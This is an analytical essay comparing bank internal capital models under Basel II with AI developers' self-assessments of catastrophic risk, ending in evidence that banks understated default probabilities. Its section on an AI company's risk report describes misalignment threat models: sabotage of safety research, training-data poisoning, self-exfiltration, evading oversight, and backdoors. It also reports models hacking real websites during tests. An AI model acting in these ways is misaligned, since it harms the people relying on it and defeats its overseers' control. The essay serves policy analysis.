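# Bank internal models as a template for regulating AI developers' self-assessments of risk

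## Bank internal models and AI developers' risk assessments

In bank regulation, an internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its risks. With its supervisor's permission, the bank uses the model to set its capital requirement, the minimum loss-absorbing funding it must have relative to those risks. The supervisor is the public authority that examines the bank and can restrict it. Large banks have used internal models this way since the late 1990s, and regulators have spent much of the time since the 2008 financial crisis limiting the practice.

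Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do something that looks similar. Each assesses how dangerous its own models are and whether its safeguards suffice, and publishes some of the evidence. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have begun to attach legal duties to these self-assessments. Whether the bank arrangement is a good template for those duties depends on how it works, beginning with what capital is for.

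### Capital, risk weights and models

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose it has lent out $100 million, of which $92 million came from depositors and bondholders and $8 million, its equity, came from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the equity is gone, and the remaining $2 million falls on the depositors, the bondholders or whoever rescues the bank. In good years, though, shareholders earn a higher return on each dollar when the bank has less equity, so banks left to themselves tend to have less of it than the public would want, which is why the law sets a minimum.

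A bank's minimum capital depends on what it owns. Regulators multiply the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital equal to a percentage of the total. Under the first international rules, a rich country's government bonds had a weight of zero, a home mortgage 50 percent and a loan to a company 100 percent, and the requirement was 8 percent. A bank with $100 million in each would have risk-weighted assets of 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million, and would need $12 million of capital. This kind of calculation, in which the regulator sets the weights, is called the standardized approach.

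The weakness of the old capital charge was that it treated safe and risky loans alike. A loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a failing one both had a weight of 100 percent, so the bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 lent. Because the failing firm paid more interest, a bank seeking the best return on its equity had a reason to turn away the safe borrower. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, compare the charge to a flat tax that distorted lending.

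A bank with an internal model uses its own records to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. A formula written by the regulator turns that estimate into a weight. If the solid manufacturer's weight were 30 percent, the capital needed for each $100 lent to it would fall from $8 to $2.40. The bank designs and calibrates the model, but the supervisor must approve it before the bank can use the results to calculate its required capital. Developing a model and getting it approved is costly, and in Germany, which Behn and his colleagues studied, only the larger banks adopted internal models, while the others stayed on the standardized approach.

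The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards have no legal force until countries write them into law. Its first accord, in 1988, introduced the risk weights and the 8 percent capital requirement. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models to estimate losses on the securities they trade. Basel II, in 2004, extended this permission to ordinary loans, which make up most of a typical bank's assets. In 2017 the Committee completed Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. It ended the use of internal models for some kinds of risk and set an output floor, under which a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of the standardized figure.

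Basel II also placed the models within a framework of three "pillars." Pillar 1 is the capital calculation. Under Pillar 2, the supervisor reviews the whole bank, including risks that the calculation leaves out, and can demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can react. The framework was designed so that a supervisor could overrule a bank's own number and outsiders could see at least part of the basis for it.

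### What an AI self-assessment contains

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a full-length example of a developer's self-assessment. The 186-page report was published on August 14 and covers the company's models and conduct as of July 15. It therefore includes an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding and for generating data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a system card accompanies each release and describes one model, including any change it makes to the overall risk picture, while a risk report comes out at intervals and covers all the models and the safeguards around them.

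The August report is built on three threat models, that is, accounts of how a catastrophe might come about.

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** An AI system that people rely on heavily, and that has access to sensitive assets, acts against its developer's intentions and conceals it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, among them sabotage of safety research, poisoning of the data used to train later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers.
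- **Automated research and development.** AI speeds up research, above all research on AI itself, so much that it threatens international security or upsets the balance of power. The capability threshold, meaning the level of ability at which the developer's duties change, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic divides this in two. One threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. The other concerns a model that could stand in for the handful of specialists whom a team would need to develop a new one.

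Cybersecurity is not among the three, although Anthropic tests for it at length in its system cards.

The reasoning about misalignment is the most formal. As the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets it out, Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It then separates misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these,

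risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop).

Banks multiply in much the same way to work out the expected loss on a loan, but they use numbers estimated from past borrowers, while Anthropic uses verbal ratings. It rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely," expected harm from known misalignment as "low," and harm from the unknown pervasive kind as "somewhat likely to be mitigated." Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving traces, and concedes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

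Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in its February 2026 report and raised the rating to "low" in August. The formula did not produce this change. According to thezvi, Anthropic held that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic attributes the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. One disclosure concerned a lapse in Anthropic's own testing. In 141,006 test runs, its models had unintended open access to the internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to thezvi, the company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

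The size of this step is unclear because Anthropic does not strictly define either term. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in a model, as "low." A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could never have been "very low" unless it left that risk out. If a bank reported a total below one of its components, the error would be obvious, but with verbal ratings it is unclear whether there is an error at all.

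There are more measurements for the other two threat models. For automated research, thezvi reports results from CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root causes of real problems that came up inside Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent and Model 2 solved 62.8 percent; Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The company rated the risk low, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect gains in ability, an admission quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was low but, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

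Much of the evidence on weapons is expert opinion. For the September system card, specialists worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded from these assessments and a set of automated tests that the model should be treated as able to help with known weapons, that it could not replace the rare specialist, and that the risk with safeguards in place was "low, but still not negligible."

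A developer can also misjudge its own safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for this risk too, from "very low" to "low." The earlier rating was wrong because the company had believed the filters were working everywhere.

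Other developers organize the work differently. Each has a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company tests each model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then decides whether the model has reached a level called High, which requires safeguards before release, or Critical, which also requires them during development. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests designed to give notice before a model reaches one. If a model does reach one, the company must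 make a written case that its safeguards are adequate before releasing it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly assess whether a given model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic does that too, but it also states how much risk it thinks remains across the whole company after taking everything into account. This second judgment is more like a bank's internal model, and it is also harder for an outsider to test.

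### What the law asks of developers' own assessments

The EU has gone furthest in prescribing what developers' risk assessments should contain. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Makers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter write a safety framework and assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable using their own criteria, set in advance, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

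California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full only to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, which matters for a model like Model 2. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk also violates the law. Anthropic addresses both the California law and the EU code in a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

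New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The office in charge is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, so the connection to bank regulation comes partly from having the same agency oversee both.

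Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

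Most of these rules correspond to Pillar 3 of the Basel framework. The state laws mainly require developers to publish their own thinking on risk and to follow what they have published. The Illinois audits and the EU's AI Office are the beginnings of a Pillar 2. Little in them resembles the permission at the centre of the bank regime. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to get an authority's approval of its self-assessment before releasing a model.

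### Accuracy in exchange for checking

Regulators let banks use their own models because a bank knows more about its borrowers than any table of risk weights can capture. The same argument largely applies to AI. A rule based on computing power treats two models of the same size alike, even if only one is closely monitored. Anthropic's assessment can account for monitoring and for Mythos 5.1 being a weak source of new ideas in biology. Anthropic can also update the assessment within weeks of bad news, as happened with the August rating.

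A regulator that relies on a firm's own risk estimate gives up a figure it can work out for itself. Someone with access, skill and the power to refuse then has to check the firm's figure. German supervisors had that power when Basel II arrived in 2007. They certified models one loan portfolio at a time and, as Behn and his colleagues describe in their Cato Institute brief, withheld approval until they were comfortable that a model was reliable. The regulator also decided how much capital a given estimate required. Anthropic both estimates the risk and sets the thresholds against which the estimate is judged, two of which it updated in the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's own governance, can ask for an outside review of the report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

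In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a remedy borrowed from banking. Developers would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the group Amodei named as an example. The objection is sound for voluntary arrangements, but a statute could address it.

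A statute would do less about a problem raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. If a bank estimates that each of a thousand similar borrowers has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, its supervisor can wait a year and check whether about ten defaulted. Nobody has yet specified what an inspector would have to find at Anthropic or any other AI company to show that a risk rated "low" should have been rated "medium."

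## The influence of large banks and large AI developers on their own rules

Someone will have to decide what "low" and "medium" mean for AI risk, and most of the people who know enough to do it work for the developers. The Basel Committee had a similar problem in the late 1990s. It wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely, but the large banks that would have to meet those requirements held the loan records and had most of the practical experience of modelling them.

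### How banks' own estimates entered Basel II

The flat risk weights of the 1988 accord favoured risky borrowers and also let banks cut their capital requirements without cutting their risk, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. For example, a bank could securitize its loans by packaging them and selling investors claims on the payments, which took the loans off its balance sheet. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explains the turn to internal models as a response to such arbitrage. The Committee announced its review of the accord in September 1998. Its stated aims included keeping the overall level of capital from falling and promoting fair competition between banks.

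Since November 1997, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large American and European banks, had been pressing the Committee to recognize banks' own risk measurements. *From failure to failure*, by the political scientist Ranjit Lall (2012), traces the Committee's response. Regulators were doubtful at first. Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" because outsiders could not see how banks arrived at their ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. By the middle of 2000 every member supported it, and a Committee working group was settling the details informally with the IIF. The second draft, in 2001, set out the new approach at length.

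The Institute of International Finance (IIF) could move early because it knew the regulators. A former chairman of the Basel Committee had helped found it, and William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the Basel II talks, was an old friend of its managing director. The IIF set up a group to advise on the drafting before negotiations had begun. Most smaller banks learned what was happening from the second draft. Lall quotes the vice-president of an association of American community banks, who said that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone." When five large developing countries complained in 2002 that the rules would put their banks at a disadvantage, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process.

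However, the large banks did not get everything they wanted. In testimony for the Senate's *Hearing on an Update of the New Basel Capital Accord*, the law professor Daniel Tarullo (2006) recalled that many of them had asked in 1998 to use their full credit risk models. Such a model covers the whole loan book, including the chance that many borrowers default together, and produces the capital figure directly. The Committee refused because it did not trust the data and saw no good way to validate the results. As a compromise, it let banks supply the estimates but kept control of the formula.

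Banks then criticized one version of the formula after another, and the Committee spent about three years revising it. According to Tarullo, the banks' attitude improved only when it became likely that the changes would lower their capital requirements substantially. He inferred that they thought little of the method but would accept it if it lowered their requirements enough. Later events fit his reading. In 2006, American regulators proposed limits on how far a bank's requirement could fall, and four of the largest banks asked to use the standardized approach instead.

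In a trial calculation by the American agencies, the minimum capital requirement of banks using the most advanced version of the approach fell by 15.5 percent on average. The Committee's 2006 study put the reduction for such banks at up to 26.7 percent, while banks on the standardized approach faced an increase of 1.7 percent. These changes were incompatible with the Committee's aims of keeping overall capital steady and competition fair. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) found that after Germany introduced Basel II, the large banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the banks that did not.

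Tarullo rejected the argument that capital could safely fall because the formulas produced lower requirements. He told the senators that the regulators "made up the formulas." A model can help rank loans by risk, but it can't determine how much capital is enough, because that depends on how one weighs more lending against the cost to the public of failed banks. Tarullo (2008) returned to the subject in *Banking on Basel*, after the subprime crisis had begun, and asked whether banks would have been sounder with the new accord fully in force. The Committee had implicitly conceded that spring that the accord needed strengthening.

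### How much of this was capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. Lall thinks this happened to the Basel Committee, mainly because of timing. A group that gets involved while a rule is still a rough outline can shape it easily. Regulators then build later drafts on the first, and firms spend money preparing to comply. Starting again gets harder each month, so groups that arrive late may lose even if they have good arguments.

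The industry's expertise made its early access more valuable. The Committee had planned a separate capital charge for credit derivatives, contracts that pass the risk of default from one party to another. The derivatives industry argued that losses on them had been minimal, and the Committee dropped the charge in September 2001. A former member later admitted that the industry had been persuasive on a point that the financial crisis proved false. The Committee also lowered the capital that some banks had to hold against securitized loans. In the 1999 draft, a top-rated security backed by loans had a risk weight of 20 percent, which at an 8 percent requirement means $1.60 of capital for every $100. In the final accord, the weight was 7 percent, or 56 cents, for banks with internal models and still 20 percent for banks on the standardized approach.

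Outsiders could not easily check any of this. The Committee met in private and published no record of whom it had consulted. National legislators usually had to endorse its agreements, but few could understand them. Behn and colleagues report that under the finished rules, many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. Tarullo warned the Senate that Congress would find it nearly impossible to tell how well regulators were supervising such a system.

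Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, objects that scholars often use capture to explain regulatory failures without understanding how it works. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), examined lobbying campaigns over Basel II, both internationally and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He found important cases of influence, but he also found that influence depended far more on circumstances than talk of capture suggests. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that was enough was fragile.

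The Committee's refusal to accept full credit risk models supports Young's argument. Its adoption of internal ratings is harder for him to explain, but it may fit his point about business conflict. The banks that stood to lose did not get involved until the Committee had decided, so there was little conflict while it could still have changed the outcome.

Lall's own account of Basel III also suggests that capture has limits. In 2009, with voters angry at the banks, G-20 leaders took over the agenda and demanded higher capital. The IIF's managing director complained that politicians had pushed the central bankers aside. In 2010 the work went back to the Committee, and the banks regained some influence. Jacques de Larosière's report for the EU had called for more capital in February 2009, but by October he was leading an IIF group and warning that too many new ratios could be "lethal." The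 IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output in the main rich economies by 3.1 percent by 2015. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another international body, estimated the loss at 0.38 percent over five years.

The minimum for the best-quality capital rose from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Lall counts this as a failure because the largest banks already held more than twice the new minimum before the crisis. But regulatory capture does not easily explain why the requirement more than doubled. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that large banks were most successful on technical details, in closed committees, when few other people were paying attention.

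### Safety frameworks and a FINRA for AI

AI developers also began setting their own safety practices before lawmakers required them. In July 2023, as Lawfare recounts, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments to a set of safety practices from seven companies. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The EU code and California's SB 53, which both rely on such frameworks, came only in 2025. Lawmakers therefore adopted a form of regulation that the companies had designed. Hardly anyone else had a method to offer, which is much the same reason the Basel Committee turned to banks, so this isn't necessarily regulatory capture. But the companies now have staff, documents and tests built around these frameworks, and a legislature that wanted something different would have to replace them.

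Several 2026 proposals would go further and give developers a formal part in writing the rules. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals.

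Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a version for AI in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Google published its own in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued for one in a personal essay on July 14. That month Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC. The plan would give both the AI industry and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Bloomberg story as republished by Claims Journal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal. If Young is right about business conflict, agreement among these rivals makes them more likely to get what they ask for.

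Thomas's main argument is that a body every frontier developer must join, with an antitrust exemption, would solve two problems of competition. A developer that spends extra months on testing loses customers to one that does not, and competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. The body could also act quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The body could also pay around $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, which Congress does not allow for civil servants. In his example, a developer whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to test it further before release, and the body could suspend the model if the developer did not.

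Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes safeguards against capture. Independent members would hold a majority on the body's board, as they do at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry. The supervising agency could require the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the response was inadequate. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its funding.

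The history of Basel II is a reason to look at who drafts the rules. In Thomas's design, technical staff draft them in committees that include people on loan from the developers, and the board then approves them. Thomas also suggests that developers set up a voluntary version before Congress acts. As an inducement, he says that those who join would gain "first-mover advantage in setting norms likely to persist." Lall uses the same term, "first-mover advantage," to explain how the large banks captured the Basel Committee.

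Thomas would require public comment and agency approval for new rules, but these would only partly limit large developers' influence. The Basel Committee also took public comments, and those from small banks changed little. Agency approval helps if the staff understand what they are approving, but one of the main arguments for a private body is that the government cannot hire enough people with that understanding. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests frontier models, so it would start with some expertise.

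In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating the writing of safety standards from the testing of models. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. They cite credit-rating agencies as a warning, since these were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. They would also tie funding to access in multiyear agreements that cover models used only inside the company, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. These measures offer better protection than a balanced board because they apply while people are still deciding what counts as safe. They do not solve the shortage of experts outside the companies, as Nguyen, Tabassi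 and Duffy acknowledge.

Others would keep more of the work in public hands. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now writing for the Roosevelt Institute, allows self-regulatory bodies a limited role, but warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at public expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins, in *Fear Itself* (2026), wants workers and civil society to take part in oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar case for the public interest. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, a 2024 Brookings article that Wheeler co-wrote, called for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, because without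 them companies would cut corners to compete. Thomas also wants such standards, but the two differ over how far to trust the industry to write them.

Thomas responds to Steele's worry about established companies by arguing that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. German banking was different, because the cost of an approved model was prohibitive for a small bank. But rules can favour the companies that write them in other ways. Thomas's plan would deny a vote to two groups that compete with the voting companies. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have to follow the supervising agency's rules but would have no part in the private body, and foreign developers would have to comply without a vote.

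### The charge against Anthropic's chief executive

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, a common regime for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which is ahead commercially, is preparing to go public, and already follows the practices its competitors would be forced to adopt. Karpf would prefer that the government enforce its own rules.

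A critic of strict AI regulation has made the same charge. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture." Sacks had complained in July that America was "tying itself in knots," partly through calls for government approval of AI models. Karpf fears that rules shaped by the industry will be too weak, while the usual worry behind Sacks's phrase is that established companies want rules heavy enough to burden their competitors. Basel II offers some support for both concerns, because large banks' capital requirements fell and the cost of the new system kept smaller banks from adopting it.

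In Amodei's defense, his proposals would also bind Anthropic. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The November plan would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic's staff already rely heavily on the unreleased Model 2 for coding, so such a rule could hurt the company considerably. The IIF, by contrast, was asking for a method that would lower its own members' requirements.

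This answers part of the charge. The large German banks were also bound by the rules on internal models and paid heavily to comply, but they still gained an advantage over their smaller competitors. A voluntary commitment is also weaker evidence than a legal one. Thomas notes that Anthropic recently gave up an earlier safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." A statute would prevent Anthropic and other developers from abandoning such a guarantee at will. The cost to Anthropic would then depend on how a "much stronger" model was defined, and its own researchers would be among the best qualified to draft that definition.

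## What happened when banks' own estimates set their capital

Under Basel II, a bank that put lower risk estimates into the regulator's formula needed less capital. Economists have since been able to check whether the estimates were too low, because central banks keep records of which borrowers defaulted.

### The formula for a company loan

The formula for a loan to a company has four inputs. One is the borrower's probability of default (PD). The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after selling any collateral. The exposure at default is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults, and the maturity (M) is the number of years left on the loan. Banks on the "foundation" version of the approach estimate only the PD and take the regulator's values for the rest. Banks on the "advanced" version estimate the other inputs too.

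In an average year the bank loses PD × LGD on each euro lent, and regulators expect it to cover this loss from its income and reserves. Capital is for worse years. The formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, subtracts the average loss, and adjusts for maturity:

K = LGD × [N(t) − PD] × m

K is the capital required for each euro lent, N(t) is the borrower's PD in the bad year, and m is the maturity adjustment. The value of t comes from a second equation:

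t = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] ÷ √(1 − R)

The Basel Committee explained its reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005; IRB means "internal ratings-based"). A company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. If changes in the value of those assets follow a bell curve, the function G converts a probability of default (PD) into a point on the curve. For a PD of 1 percent, the point is −2.33, so the company defaults if the change in its assets' value is more than 2.33 standard deviations below average. G(0.999), which is 3.09, represents an economy so bad that it occurs one year in a thousand. The correlation R measures how closely the company's fortunes follow the economy. A bad economy moves the default point toward the middle of the curve, and N converts the new point back into a much higher probability of default.

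The regulator also sets R and m. To a very close approximation,

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

m = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The asset correlation R falls from 24 percent for the safest companies toward 12 percent for the riskiest, because the Basel Committee judged that weak companies tend to fail for reasons of their own. The maturity adjustment m is larger for longer loans, since the borrower has more time to deteriorate. The risk weight is the capital requirement K multiplied by 12.5, the inverse of the 8 percent requirement.

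Take a €100 million loan with an LGD of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years:

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| PD in the bad year, N(t) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Average yearly loss, subtracted | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Maturity adjustment (m) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
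| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

Halving the PD lowers the risk weight from about 92 to 70 percent and the capital from about €7.4 million to €5.6 million. The same two weights appear in the Committee's table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A given reduction in the PD saves most on safe borrowers. Taking a quarter of a percentage point off the PD lowers the risk weight by about 10 points if the PD starts at 1 percent, and by about 20 points if it starts at 0.5 percent. On the advanced version, the LGD matters even more, because halving it halves the capital. (The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter, set the foundation LGD for an ordinary unsecured company loan at 40 percent, which would lower both results by a ninth.)

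The Committee chose such an extreme year partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. That margin works well if some estimates are too high and others too low, but less well if most are too low.

### Two banks, one German borrower

The best test comes from Germany, where supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 applied to use internal models, and they made about half of the loans. During the changeover, each of the 45 had some loans in approved portfolios and others in portfolios still awaiting approval. The bank reported a probability of default (PD) for both kinds of loan, but only the PDs in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

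Because many companies borrow from more than one bank, Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default (PD) in the same year, where one estimate affected the bank's capital requirement and the other did not. PD describes the company, not the loan, so the two estimates should have been close. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower. For the median borrower, with a PD of 0.38 percent, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital needed for each €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

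The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, banks estimated an average probability of default of 1.8 percent in approved portfolios, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the borrowers defaulted each year. In the portfolios awaiting approval, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession of 2009 can't explain this, because it affected both kinds of portfolio and the gap persisted in the recovery.

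The errors were largest for the loans reported as safest, where understating the probability of default (PD) lowers required capital the most. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD. In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of borrowers defaulted, almost nine times as many. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending in this group from €1.90 to €6.10. Across all four groups, it would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. This estimate is rough, and €24.4 billion of it comes from the safest group, where defaults are rare and PDs are hardest to estimate.

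Banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) fell further short of actual defaults for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points wider in 2009 and 1 point wider in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, which an approved model can take into account but an outsider can't easily check. Banks did not lower the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio won approval, a change that a supervisor would probably have noticed.

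### Banks with little capital to spare

A lower risk estimate may save a bank close to its minimum capital requirement from having to raise new equity or cut lending, but it does little for a bank well above the minimum. In Germany, thinly capitalized banks reported lower probabilities of default than better capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year.

The pattern also appears outside Germany. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries between 2004 and 2010 as supervisors approved their models. Risk-weighted assets averaged 51.5 percent of a bank's total assets, and approval lowered that share by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, this was enough to raise the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57 to 11.21 percent without any new capital.

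The drop was concentrated among thinly capitalized banks. It was smaller in countries with stronger external audit, and larger where the supervisor had many banks with internal models to oversee. The number of banks is a crude measure of how stretched a supervisor is, but the result is plausible given what happened in Germany. Supervisors there had hundreds of models to examine, reviewed them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

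Banks also use internal models for the securities they trade. The standard measure is value-at-risk, a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its own estimate substantially more often in the next quarter. In a 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues reported that a fall of one standard deviation in equity tripled the number of losses above the estimate. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

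There is an innocent explanation for part of this. A bank tends to lose equity when markets are becoming volatile, and a model built on data from calmer months will then understate risk even if the bank doesn't intend it to. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a point in the Basel rules at which the benefit of understating risk jumps. The results supported their view that banks were trying to save capital.

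How a bank might do this without breaking a rule is the subject of work by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. They collected details of the trading models at 17 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019, and compared three choices that regulators leave open:

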